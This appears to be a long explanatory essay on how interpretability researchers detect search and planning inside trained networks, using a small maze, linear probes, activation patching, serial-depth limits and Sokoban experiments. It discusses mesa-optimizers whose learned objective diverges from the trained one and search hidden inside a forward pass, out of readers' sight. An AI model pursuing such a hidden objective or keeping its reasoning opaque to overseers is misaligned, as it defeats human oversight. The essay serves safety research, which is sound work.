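# Detecting general-purpose search inside a trained neural network

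## What counts as search inside a trained network

A neural network turns an input into an output through many steps of simple arithmetic, using numbers set by training. Nobody writes the resulting procedure. It may consist of stored responses or rules of thumb. In some networks it may be a search, which is a computation that considers alternatives and chooses one based on an evaluation of them. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, have looked for search in networks that play chess or solve puzzles, and in language models.

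Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a network is searching. Two networks can choose the same move in every position tested, even though one has memorised the moves and the other works them out. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the example of chess openings. A program can memorise a book of them, or a much shorter program can look through the consequences of moves and perhaps arrive at the same replies, using more computation each time it runs. The difference matters when a situation arises that the stored answers don't cover.

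### One maze, three ways to solve it

A very small maze can show the difference. It has four columns and three rows, with walls on two squares. A piece starts on B1 and has to reach D3, moving one square at a time.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | | start | | |
| **2** | | wall | wall | |
| **3** | | | | goal |

Planning researchers have a standard notation for such problems. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) gives it as ⟨S, s₀, G, A, f⟩. S is the set of possible states (the ten open squares), s₀ is the starting state (B1), and G is the set of goal states (only D3). A gives the moves available in each state, and the transition function f gives the state that results from making a move in a given state. A plan is a sequence of available moves that leads from s₀ to a state in G. Moving the goal changes only G.

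The crudest solver is a lookup table with nine entries, one for each open square other than D3. The table lists "right" for B1 and C1 and "down" for D1 and D2, so the piece moves right twice, then down twice.

A heuristic is a rule that gives or guides a choice without working through its consequences. Here, a heuristic can do the same job in less space by moving the piece sideways until it is in the goal's column, then up or down towards the goal. From B1, this also gives right, right, down, down.

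The last solver is A* (pronounced "A star"), a classic search algorithm. It keeps a list of squares it has reached and scores each by adding the moves made so far to an estimate of the moves remaining. The estimate is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the square and the goal, ignoring walls. From B1 the piece can go to A1, which scores 1 + 5 = 6, or to C1, which scores 1 + 3 = 4. A* always continues from the square with the lowest score, so it goes through C1 to D1 (2 + 2), D2 (3 + 1) and D3 (4 + 0). A1 stays on the list with a score of 6, and A* never returns to it. The output is again right, right, down, down.

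Now the goal moves.

| Goal | Lookup table | Column-then-row rule | A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | right, right, down, down | right, right, down, down | right, right, down, down |
| A3 | walks to D3 | left, down, down | left, down, down |
| B3 | walks to D3 | stuck against the wall at B2 | left, down, down, right |

With the goal on A3, the table fails but the rule still works, because it takes the goal as an input. Success on a new goal therefore doesn't prove that a solver is searching. Putting the goal on B3 separates the rule from A*, because B3 is directly below the start with a wall between them. Both of A*'s first options now score 1 + 3 = 4. If it tries C1 first, the next square, D1, scores 2 + 4 = 6. That is worse than A1's score of 4, so A* leaves that path and goes around the wall on the left. Neither the table nor the rule has a step that corresponds to this backtracking.

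A lookup table could pass even this test. With 90 entries, one for each pair of start and goal, it would match A* on every problem in this maze. It would fail if a wall moved, but more tables could cover the other arrangements. A network could conceivably store a table for each of the 4,096 wall arrangements that twelve squares allow, but not for each of the 2⁶⁴ that an 8 × 8 board allows. Behavioural evidence for search therefore gets stronger as the range of problems exceeds what a network could memorise, and in a small domain it may never be strong.

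Of the 256 possible sequences of four moves, exactly one takes the piece from B1 to D3. *Searching for Search* proposes that a process that finds a solution among 2ᴺ candidates does N bits of optimization (here eight), and suggests asking where those bits come from. The table's bits come from whoever filled it in, or from training, while A* has to produce most of its bits each time it runs, with some help from its distance estimate.

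Heuristics can be part of search, so the two should not be treated as opposites. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how heuristics turn depth-first and breadth-first search, which go through the states one by one, into best-first search, which expands the parts of the tree with the best heuristic scores. Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked in a similar way. In the maze, A* and the column-then-row rule both use the column and row distances to the goal, so a researcher who found those distances inside a network would learn very little about which procedure it was running.

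### The definitions

Most later discussion starts from a definition by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space", made up of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies, for options that rate well on some objective, and if that objective is itself "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that fits this description. The training algorithm is an optimizer too, since it searches over weights, and the paper calls it the base optimizer. ("Mesa" comes from the Greek for "below", as the counterpart of "meta".)

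Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends only on the algorithm it runs, not on what it achieves. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no search for ways of doing so; the cap's designer did the searching. The lookup table likewise isn't an optimizer, however often it gets the piece to D3. The column-then-row rule also fails, because it represents the goal explicitly but doesn't compare options against it. A* passes, because the squares on its list are the options and the goal is stored in an identifiable place. The word "explicitly" will be a problem later, since a goal can shape what a system does without being written down anywhere in it.

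*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) argued that people use "optimization" for two different things and that the mesa-optimizer definition covers only one. In selection, an algorithm can try any element of a space of options, get feedback on each, and output only its final choice. In control, a system such as a heat-seeking missile uses sensors and actuators to follow a single path, and every adjustment along the way counts. Thermostats are also controllers, as are plants, which achieve fairly complicated things with no target stored in any one place. A chess program is a controller when seen from outside, because it has to play each game well move by move, but it uses selection internally, because it evaluates many moves before making one.

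All three maze solvers are controllers in this sense, but only A* has selection inside. A search can only be as good as the model it searches in, so a system can search and still control badly. If A*'s transition function wrongly listed B2 as open, for example, A* would still be searching, but it would return a plan that runs into the wall. Demski describes selection and control as two clusters without defining them formally, and ends by suggesting that the distinction may be between kinds of analysis more than kinds of object.

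*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) offers a more practical definition. Planning in their field usually means consulting a model of the environment, but they studied an agent that learned from reward by trial and error and had no such model built in. They therefore define plans as sequences of potential future actions, and require that the agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences by any method, and be influenced by them when it acts. Bush and colleagues point out that this stays close to older usage. In classical AI, planning is the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal state, and in neuroscience it is the choice of actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

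Research on language models has led to a weaker definition. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, count a model as planning if it meets two conditions. First, an internal feature must encode a token (a word or piece of a word) that the model will only produce later. Second, suppressing that feature early on must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. A model can meet both conditions without weighing one continuation against another.

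General-purpose search is a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. This definition concerns only inputs and outputs, so the process need not list whole plans and test them one at a time. A*, for example, finds a path through a grid by solving the smaller problems of how to reach various squares along the way. On this view, evaluating a plan's consequences is a way to check that the process works, and may or may not be a step within it. Such a process is retargetable, meaning that it will serve a different goal when only the goal input changes.

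Two more solvers show where the definitions differ. One stores the whole route "right, right, down, down", loads it at the start and outputs it. The other runs A* with the coordinates of D3 hard-coded, so no input can change the goal.

| Solver | Later move held early and used | Planning, by the three conditions | Mesa-optimizer (if learned) | General-purpose search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, one move per square | no | no | no | no |
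| Stored route, recited | yes | no | no | no |
| A* with D3 fixed inside | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A* with the goal as an input | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last column depends heavily on the word "broad". The table with 90 entries returns a correct route to any goal in its maze, and it is disqualified only because ten squares are a narrow range. Reasonable people also disagree about some cases. One is a rule that measures the distance to the goal from each neighbouring square and steps to the nearest one. It compares alternatives one move deep, so it counts as a search in the broad sense, though only barely. *Searching for Search* reports similar disagreement over evolution by natural selection and over gradient descent, the usual method of training networks.

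### Why anyone looks for it

Interest in detecting search comes mainly from AI safety. If a trained network searches, its objective may differ from the one its developers rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues call the network's own objective the mesa-objective and illustrate the problem with another maze. An agent earns reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may navigate just as skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

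Watching the agent in the training mazes would never reveal this, but reading the target of its search might, even before anyone changed the doors. The target is easy to find in hand-written algorithms. In A*, for example, it is a coordinate. Some researchers also hope to replace the target of a learned search with one they choose. *Searching for Search* says that nobody yet knows what form the target takes in a learned search, or how it connects to the rest of the mechanism.

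Finding no search would also be informative, because a network that does not search has no mesa-objective and so cannot have one that differs from the training objective. This would not show that the network is safe. Demski thinks a powerful controller with no internal search could still be severely misaligned, though not by explicitly planning a betrayal. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

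### Four claims of rising strength

"The network plans" can mean several things, and researchers often describe evidence for a weaker version in terms that suggest a stronger one. We can split the statement into four claims, each harder to establish than the one before.

1. **The network represents the future.** Its internal state contains information about moves or situations still to come.
2. **It uses that representation to act.** Altering the information alters the present move in the way one would predict.
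3. **It compares alternatives.** At least two options are present inside it, and some evaluation of them decides which one prevails.
4. **It can do so for a broad range of goals.** The same machinery serves a new goal when only the goal input changes.

A network that satisfies the first two claims has look-ahead: it represents future moves or states and uses them to choose the present move. It can do this along a single line of moves without considering any alternative. The stored route in the maze has only this kind of look-ahead, as does any language model that meets the test of Nainani and colleagues. The three conditions of Bush and colleagues also require evaluation, although an agent could meet them by checking one plan at a time and repairing it if it fails. The mesa-optimizer definition requires the comparison of alternatives and an explicit objective. Only general-purpose search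 requires the last claim.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) similarly separates the lower and upper claims in a checklist for agents of the kind Bush and colleagues studied. The items on probing cover whether representations of future consequences can be recovered from the agent's internal state, and whether they reach several steps ahead. The items on planning features include whether the agent revises a plan when the route is blocked or inferior, and whether it can extend several partial plans in parallel.

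A* illustrates what would count as evidence that a network compares options. With the goal on D3, the route through C1 scores 4 and the one through A1 scores 6. If someone raised the score of C1 to 8 while the program was running, A* would follow A1 down the left side and along the bottom row, where the total stays at 6, and return that longer route instead. An experimenter who could find two such scores in a network, change one, and see the network switch to the other option would have strong evidence that it compares them. Many experiments look only for the chosen route, and finding it leaves unclear whether the network compared it with any other.

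### The instruments

A network's weights are the numbers fixed by training. Its activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input, and a forward pass is one run from input to output. For a network that solved the maze, moving the goal from D3 to B3 would change the activations but not the weights. Any plan for the current maze must therefore be in the activations, and any general machinery for producing plans must be in the weights.

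The most common instrument for reading activations is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one chosen quantity. Take the activations at some point in the network as a list of d numbers, *g*. For each possible answer *k* the probe has its own list of d numbers, *w*ₖ, and computes a score

*l*ₖ = *w*ₖᵀ*g*,

which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. In the maze, one could record the activations while the piece is still on B1, label each recording with the direction in which the piece later leaves D1 (or "never", if it does not pass that way), fit the *w*ₖ on some of the recordings, and test them on the rest.

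Success would support the claim that the network represents the future, but the probe's accuracy could have other explanations. If the goal were on D3 in every recording, the label would always be "down" and any probe would score perfectly. The probe might also be computing the answer itself from a description of the board. Bush and colleagues check for this by training a second probe on the raw input and comparing the two. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the field, Bereska and Gavves (2024) note that a probe's performance may reflect its own capacity to learn, which is one reason for keeping it linear. A probe can also detect something that is only correlated with the intended quantity. *Searching for Search* mentions probes that seemed to detect "king safety" in the chess program AlphaZero but might equally have been detecting the number of pieces on the board.

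None of this shows that the network uses what the probe finds. For that, researchers intervene.

Bereska and Gavves describe a standard four-step procedure for activation patching. In the maze, we first run the network with the goal on D3 and save its activations. This is the clean run. Second, we run the network on a "corrupted" input, identical except that the goal is on B3. Third, we repeat the corrupted run but replace some chosen activations with the saved ones. Fourth, we check the output. If the first move flips from left to right, the replaced activations were enough to carry the difference between the two goals. Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests whether those activations were necessary. The two results can differ because a network may hold the same information in two places, either of which would be enough.

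Ablation removes a component to see what depends on it. The experimenter sets its activations to zero, their average over many inputs, noise, or values from an unrelated run. A network given activations unlike any it met in training may break, in which case the experiment doesn't show what the component was for. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reduce this risk in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They erase only the value that a component carries over from the previous step and let the network recompute the component from the current board. This removes the component's memory while keeping its activations close to normal.

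The last instrument turns the probe around. Since *w*ₖ is the direction in which the activations score higher for answer *k*, adding it to them,

*g*′ = *g* + α*w*ₖ,

should push the network towards representing *k*. The number α sets the strength of the push. Bush and colleagues find that the method works worst at the extremes: too small a push changes little, and too large a one takes the activations outside their usual range. In the maze, one could add the vector for "never" at the position that stands for C1 and see whether the piece now sets off to the left, on the six-move route to D3. If it did, and went on to complete that route, the representation would look a good deal like a plan in use.

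A network may be searching even when all these tools find nothing. *Searching for Search* observes that an experimenter may intend to test whether a network considers candidates, but actually test whether it considers them in a format that a linear probe can read. The candidates may also be something other than routes. Every path from the top row of the maze to the bottom one passes through either A2 or D2, so a network could choose between those two gaps and fill in the rest afterwards, which is closer to how people plan. A probe trained to find half-built routes could miss this kind of search.

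## Reasons to expect learned search, and reasons to doubt it

Training rewards a network for good outputs, regardless of how it produces them. Some researchers nevertheless expect training to produce search fairly often, while others doubt that a network could implement much of a search. Most of their arguments predate the experiments. Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory in 2019 because they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than any they could study at the time.

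### Short programs and long tables

The first reason to expect learned search is that a search algorithm can be much shorter than a table of its answers. Suppose the walls in the 12-square maze from the last section can be anywhere. For every pair of start and goal squares, each of the other ten squares may be open or a wall, so a complete lookup table needs 12 × 11 × 2¹⁰ = 135,168 entries. At two bits per move, that is about 34 kilobytes, while A* fits on a page of code. On an 8 × 8 board, the table would need about 2 × 10²² entries, but the code for A* would be no longer.

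Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer as a compressed version of the policy it carries out, since training only has to encode how to find good moves. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, they give the example of a long, complicated maze, where a list of every turn takes more space than a general path-finder. A training process that looked for the shortest program might then arrive at a solver for all mazes after seeing only one. A classifier trained on random noise would gain nothing, because noise can't be compressed.

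Variety in the task strengthens the case, and Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of why. Let P be the optimization, in bits, that training can supply, and M the number of different situations the network will face. Let x be the bits of optimization that the trained network does for itself in each situation, and f(x) what training must spend to build a network capable of that. Training spreads whatever is left over the M situations, so each one receives

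(P − f(x))/M + x

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = M. In other words, it pays to improve the search until one more bit of it costs M bits of training. Take P = 10,000 and, purely for illustration, f(x) = x².

| Situations (M) | Bits from search | Bits from tuning | Total | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
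| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With two situations search is hardly worth having, and with 200 it takes the whole budget. But the model assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, and Hubinger and colleagues admit that several of its simplifications are questionable. Real situations overlap. In a maze without walls, for example, the column-then-row rule works for every start and goal, so M is effectively 1. The realistic alternative to search is usually a good set of heuristics, which is far shorter than a table, so search may save little length.

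### Does training favour short programs?

Compression matters only if training favours compact solutions. Hubinger and colleagues give three reasons to think it does. Developers may penalise complexity directly, networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty, and a network of limited size has to use its capacity efficiently to perform well. A counting argument also supports this view. Suppose one procedure fixes 1,000 bits of the weights and another fixes 900, leaving the rest free. The second procedure then occupies a region of weight space 2¹⁰⁰ times as large, so training from a random starting point is more likely to end up there.

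It is less clear that the algorithms a network can represent compactly are also short as programs. Program length doesn't account for running time, so a three-line program that tries every possible route counts as simple even if it runs for a century. Human programmers often accept long running times to save their own time. A network's architecture sets the computation and memory available to each forward pass, and a search has to make better use of them than a collection of heuristics would. Any computation used on bad candidates could have been used for better pattern recognition.

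Hubinger and colleagues accept much of this. They expect pressure for short programs to favour mesa-optimizers and pressure for fast programs to work against them. They speculate that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. They also observed that developers used far more computation to train most models than to run them, which made it attractive to do the optimization during training.

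The strength of this objection depends on the task. Randomly generated mazes have few regularities for heuristics to exploit, so a network loses little by searching instead. Chess and Go also have too many possible lines of play for a network to learn every response during training. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well, with no search built in, would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

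Gradient descent must also be able to find a search algorithm. It improves a network in small steps, so roughly every stage on the way to search must perform better than the one before, and a partial implementation of A* might not improve performance at all. This worry seems weaker for shallow search, because comparing the squares one move ahead is already useful, and looking two moves ahead might be slightly more useful.

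### Reusing one search for many subproblems

Search problems often contain smaller search problems. To move a piece from B1 to D3, a system can first find a way to D2 and then a way from D2 to D3. Even a system rewarded only for reaching D3 could therefore use a routine that accepts any square as its target. *Searching for Search* makes this argument for systems trained on a single goal, and it is probably the best reason to expect a learned search to be retargetable.

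A general search also needs heuristics, and it can produce them for different tasks by problem relaxation. It drops some of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses that solution as a guide to the original. If we remove the walls from the maze, the length of the shortest route is the number of columns plus the number of rows, which is the estimate A* used. Every route through the real maze is still a route when the walls are gone, so the estimate never exceeds the true distance, and A* still finds a shortest route.

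The distance estimate depends on how pieces move in this environment and hardly at all on which square is the goal. Such heuristics can therefore serve many goals, which removes one objection to general-purpose search. But problem relaxation only proves that general methods for producing heuristics exist. A network could just as well learn the distance estimate directly, without learning a method for producing it.

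Learning to predict people may also lead language models to learn search. People pursue goals, so predicting what they do or write may require reasoning about optimization. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system could reuse the same machinery for its own optimization.

Search reuses the same functions many times, but a standard transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has different weights in every layer. If a search calls its evaluation function at eight successive stages, the network has to learn that function separately for each stage. *Searching for Search* concludes that this makes such algorithms much more complex to describe and probably discourages recursion.

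Eight copies are still far shorter than a table with 10²² entries, so the objection mostly weakens the case for search over heuristics. It also applies only to sequential steps. Within a layer, a transformer applies the same weights at every position in its input, so a single copy could evaluate many squares at once.

Some architectures avoid the problem. A recurrent network passes its own activations through the same weights at each step, and a looped transformer does this with a block of layers. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a text model that drafts many tokens together and revises them by running one network repeatedly, usually 12 to 16 times and at most 48.

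### A fixed number of steps

During a forward pass, information in a transformer only moves up through the layers. A procedure that needs more sequential steps than the layers provide can't run within one pass, even if its code is short.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, showed how to measure this limit. They break a network's computation into operations on at most two numbers each, and define its depth as the number of operations in the longest chain where each one needs the result of the one before. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because two pairs can be added in parallel and then their sums added together. They calculate that one forward pass of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has a depth of at most 11,662.

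Much of that goes into adding up long lists of numbers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different set of operations and approximate the depth of a standard transformer as

L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the list of activations at each position, and S the number of tokens in the input. With d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 operations. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that frontier models have around 100 layers, which would give 8,200. A maze in which A* visits 10,000 squares one after another would exceed that, even if each visit took only one operation.

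However, a network could find a path without visiting squares one at a time. It could mark the start, then all the open squares next to it, then all the open squares next to those, and would reach the goal after as many rounds as the shortest route has moves. It could go faster by working out which squares are within one move of each other, then combining those results to find which are within two moves, four, eight and so on. Six rounds cover 64 moves, enough for any shortest route on an 8 × 8 board. This requires a wider network, because it has to keep track of 4,032 ordered pairs of squares.

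The theoretical results concern what happens as problems grow. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 theorem that one forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers can be computed by circuits in the class TC⁰. The depth of these circuits stays constant as the input gets longer, and their size grows only polynomially. *Let Me Think!* (2025) takes a similar result as evidence that such a transformer can't directly decide whether two nodes in a graph are connected, which is equivalent to deciding whether a maze has a solution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve a standard class of planning problems, and they expect a network of limited depth to struggle to do much planning in one pass.

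None of this rules out search on a board of a given size, because the same theory allows a shallow circuit for any problem of fixed size, if only as an enormous lookup table. As the board grows, adding depth helps more than adding width. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) finds that slightly increasing depth with input length, by repeating layers, lets a transformer express important problems that are probably outside TC⁰. A transformer of fixed depth would probably need its width to grow faster than any polynomial to do the same.

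Language models can also take more steps by writing a chain of thought, text they produce and then read back before answering. According to *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a transformer of constant depth can simulate any circuit of size T if it writes T steps. A search spread over many forward passes leaves intermediate results in the text, where someone might read them.

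Looping a transformer's layers multiplies its depth by the number of loops, which raises the limit without leaving any text. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, may be a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist has said only that the depth of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Even if the reports are right, the looser limit would still require a search inside one forward pass to be short and wide.

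### Where the bits come from

The limit on steps matters less if a search has few candidates to try. Picking the route from B1 to D3 out of 256 sequences takes eight bits of optimization, but *Searching for Search* points out that this optimization can be done without trying candidates.

D3 is two columns to the right and two rows down, so any four-move solution contains exactly two rights and two downs. Only six of the 256 possible sequences qualify. That constraint supplies log₂(256/6), or about 5.4 bits, without using any information about the walls. A wall directly below the start eliminates the three sequences that begin with "down". The wall at C2 eliminates the two that go right and then down, leaving right, right, down, down. The walls thus supply the other 2.6 bits, and the process never tries a complete route.

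Constraints can help search even more in larger problems. In chess, a serious threat restricts every successful plan, since each must deal with it. A player can search through the threats before searching through moves. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a long journey, where almost any plan involves booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination. Such constraints are especially useful to a general-purpose search because they carry over from one goal to another.

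Bits can also come from describing the problem in fewer terms. Strong chess players remember a familiar group of pawns as one unit, so they recall real positions much better than novices do. This advantage disappears on random boards, as it must, because there are 2ᴺ strings of N bits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so no code can shorten every board without losing information. The players' concepts exclude most possible arrangements of pieces, and a larger share of the remaining arrangements is worth considering.

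This makes detection harder, because a probe for moves or routes could miss a comparison of threats, and more compressed representations have fewer regularities that would distinguish them from noise.

One clue about where to look for search comes from the logit lens, a method that reads off the answer a transformer would give if it stopped at a particular layer. Transformers often seem to find a plausible answer early and refine it in later layers. *Searching for Search* speculates that they might use a draft answer to discover a constraint, then use the constraint to improve the draft, and repeat. This process would need only a few rounds.

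### Looking for the parts of a search

If the things a search considers can vary so much, it is hard to say what an experimenter should look for. A narrow definition, such as "lists complete plans and scores them", would miss the examples above. A definition broad enough to include them would be something like "a process that starts with some set of actions, outcomes or intermediate points, repeatedly makes new sets from old ones, and ends by choosing an action". Almost anything would fit that definition. A thermostat could count, because it chooses between "up" and "down". *Searching for Search* mentions an image classifier, which narrows a huge range of images down to one label, though few people would call that search.

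One proposal is to look for the smaller operations that make up search, which are easier to define, instead of the whole search. Here are ten of them, with examples from the maze.

| Substep | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | new options appear | A1 and C1 join the list |
| Eliminating | an option drops out | B2 goes, because it is a wall |
| Evaluating | an option gets a score | C1 gets 1 + 3 |
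| Comparing | options get a ranking, without scores | C1 ranks above A1 |
| Modifying | an option changes | a route's last two moves swap places |
| Merging | fewer options stand for many | all routes through D2 become one option |
| Splitting | one option becomes several | "through D2" becomes separate routes |
| Thinking | the view of the input changes, but not the options | the maze becomes two rows joined by two gaps |
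| Rearranging | the order or grouping changes | the list goes into order of score |
| Selecting | the process continues with only some options | A* continues from C1 |

An experimenter could look for evaluation alone, or follow how these operations appear and combine during training. Finding one operation would give the experimenter a place to start looking for the others. Finding only the options the network evaluates could also be useful, for instance if one of them involved deceiving someone.

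The substeps overlap, however. Merging two options has the same result as changing one and eliminating the other, so two researchers could describe the same network differently. A single substep is also weaker evidence of search than it may seem, as the distances in the column-then-row rule showed. Evaluation is stronger evidence when the network also holds several options and uses its scores to determine which it keeps.

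Even a complete search might not reveal a goal, because a network could chain together many substeps that each helped during training but don't serve any consistent objective.

### Does everything maximise something?

A critic might say that the inquiry is empty because every system maximises some function. For any program, we can define a function that equals 1 when the output is what the program actually produces and 0 otherwise, and the program will always get the highest possible score. Hubinger and colleagues make the same observation about a bottle cap, which gets a perfect score on a function that rewards behaving like a bottle cap.

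This defeats any definition of search that relies only on finding some function that the behaviour maximises. It is a much weaker objection to a definition based on internal computation, because the lookup table in the maze contains no such function and compares no options against it. The invented function is also useless for prediction, since we would have to run the table with the goal at A3 to learn which moves the function ranks highest there. By contrast, the objective "reach the goal in as few moves as possible" implies, before we run anything, that the piece should go left and then down twice, which the table fails to do.

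A further check is retargetability, meaning whether the procedure would still work with a different objective. A program that doubles its input gives the derivative of x² at every point, but it can't differentiate x³, so it would be misleading to call it a differentiation procedure. This check is stricter than the definition of a mesa-optimizer, because A* with D3 fixed inside meets that definition but fails the check. The triviality objection is a good reason to look inside the network and to test it in new situations, but retargetability shouldn't be a requirement for every kind of search.

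### How much a negative result rules out

If linear probes find no candidate moves in a chess network, the network may still be searching in a form that the probes can't read. The result counts for something all the same, and a small calculation shows how much. Suppose a researcher thought at first that search was as likely as not, and let q be the chance that a search, if there is one, would take the form that the probe can detect. If the probe never misses that form, then after it finds nothing the probability of search is

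(1 − q)/(2 − q).

Suppose a network has a 50% chance of containing learned search, and a test detects search with probability q when it is present and never gives a false positive. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9% with q = 0.9, but only to 37.5% with q = 0.4. Most disagreement over a negative result is about q, and nobody has a good estimate of q for learned search.

*Searching for Search* suggests auditing games as one remedy. One team gives a network a known property, and another team tries to discover it. This tests whether a method can find a search that is known to be present, though a planted search may look different from one that training produced. The essay also recommends measuring many things at once when nobody knows which hypothesis to test.

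The limit on serial steps is an exception, because it applies whether or not we can recognise the candidates in the activations. It rules out a long one-by-one search in a single forward pass, but not a search that considers many squares at once.

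## Behavioural tests that need no access to the network's internals

A behavioural test is evidence for search only when search and a rival explanation predict different results. The rival explanations here are that the network uses a table of stored answers or that it uses heuristics. Most of the tests that researchers have tried give much stronger evidence against a table than against heuristics.

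### Three tests in Sokoban

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks to play Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Each level had four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. The networks learned from reward alone, without a model of the game or a ready-made search procedure.

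Their main network, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), stacks several recurrent modules and runs the stack several times before each move. DRC(3,3) has three modules and runs them three times, while DRC(1,1) has one and runs it once. The network also carries activations from one move to the next, so a computation can continue across moves.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They questioned whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly because of how it works inside. They preferred to test for things a planner ought to do well, beginning with learning from limited experience.

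The rules of a game are often easier to learn than the right move in every position, so a network that searches using the rules should need less training than one that learns the moves directly. The DRC learned faster than the networks it was compared with, but the choice of those networks makes the result hard to interpret.

| Network | Planning structure supplied by its designers | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
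|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | none | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | none | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | none | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | simulation of possible futures | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) with a flat memory | none | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | step-by-step calculation of each square's value | 12% | 56% |

All three networks with planning structure finished behind the plain convolutional network. Learning speed may mostly reflect how well an architecture suits the puzzle. The DRC's memory has the shape of the board, and replacing it with a flat list of numbers gave the much weaker LSTM. VIN's structure closely fits a simpler task, finding a way through a grid of obstacles. On that task, VIN led the DRC by 80% to 30% after a million steps, although the DRC was slightly ahead by ten million.

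Generalisation is a better test against memorisation. A table has no entries for new levels, whereas a search should do about as well on them as on old ones. When Guez and colleagues trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the training levels, and DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. On levels with seven boxes, performance fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for DRC(1,1). I2A had a previously reported loss of 34% in the same setup, even though it simulates futures explicitly.

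These results make it very unlikely that DRC(3,3) memorised levels. They are much weaker evidence against the use of heuristics, which can also generalise. For example, the rule "never push a box into a corner unless the corner is a target" is useful on any level, whether it has four boxes or seven.

The last test gave the network more time to compute before acting. Extra time could let a search improve its plan, but it wouldn't change the move chosen by a lookup table or by a heuristic that the network applies once. Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept processing the same image. This improved performance by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels. The LSTM with a flat memory didn't improve, so recurrence alone doesn't produce the effect.

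*Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) replicated this with a DRC(3,3) of 1.29 million parameters. The network's success rate on medium levels rose from 76.6% to 81.3% with six extra steps, and more than six gave no further gain. Bush and colleagues' own DRC agent also improved on medium and hard levels when given up to five extra steps.

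The 4.7-point gain is net of some losses. With six extra steps, the network solved 6.87% of levels that it had previously failed, but failed 2.23% that it had previously solved. A search that judged plans correctly and replaced its plan only with a better one would never lose a level this way.

Extra time seems to help mainly by making the agent less greedy. On levels it solved only with extra time, the first three boxes reached their targets later than they did without it, and the fourth reached its target sooner. In one example, the agent without extra time first pushed a box one square to the right. By the time it had gone back for another box, a third box could no longer reach its target. With six extra steps, the agent pushed the boxes in a different order and solved the level.

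If the network searches, harder levels should also need more time. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues measured difficulty by running A* on the same levels. The network tended to need more extra steps on levels with longer optimal solutions. The number of positions A* expanded is a more direct measure of search effort, but it correlated only weakly with the steps the network needed. The researchers suggest that the network may use different heuristics from their A* program. This is plausible, but allowing that explanation makes it harder for the test to show that a network doesn't search.

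A heuristic that needs several rounds to finish could also benefit from extra time. The DRC has a shortcut that spreads a summary of the whole board, but its filters each cover only 3 × 3 squares, so detailed information about a distant wall takes several rounds to cross the board. A rule that combines information from many squares might give better answers after more rounds without comparing two plans. Passing the thinking-time test is evidence against tables and heuristics that finish in one round, but a slower heuristic like this would also pass.

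### Why the agent walks in circles

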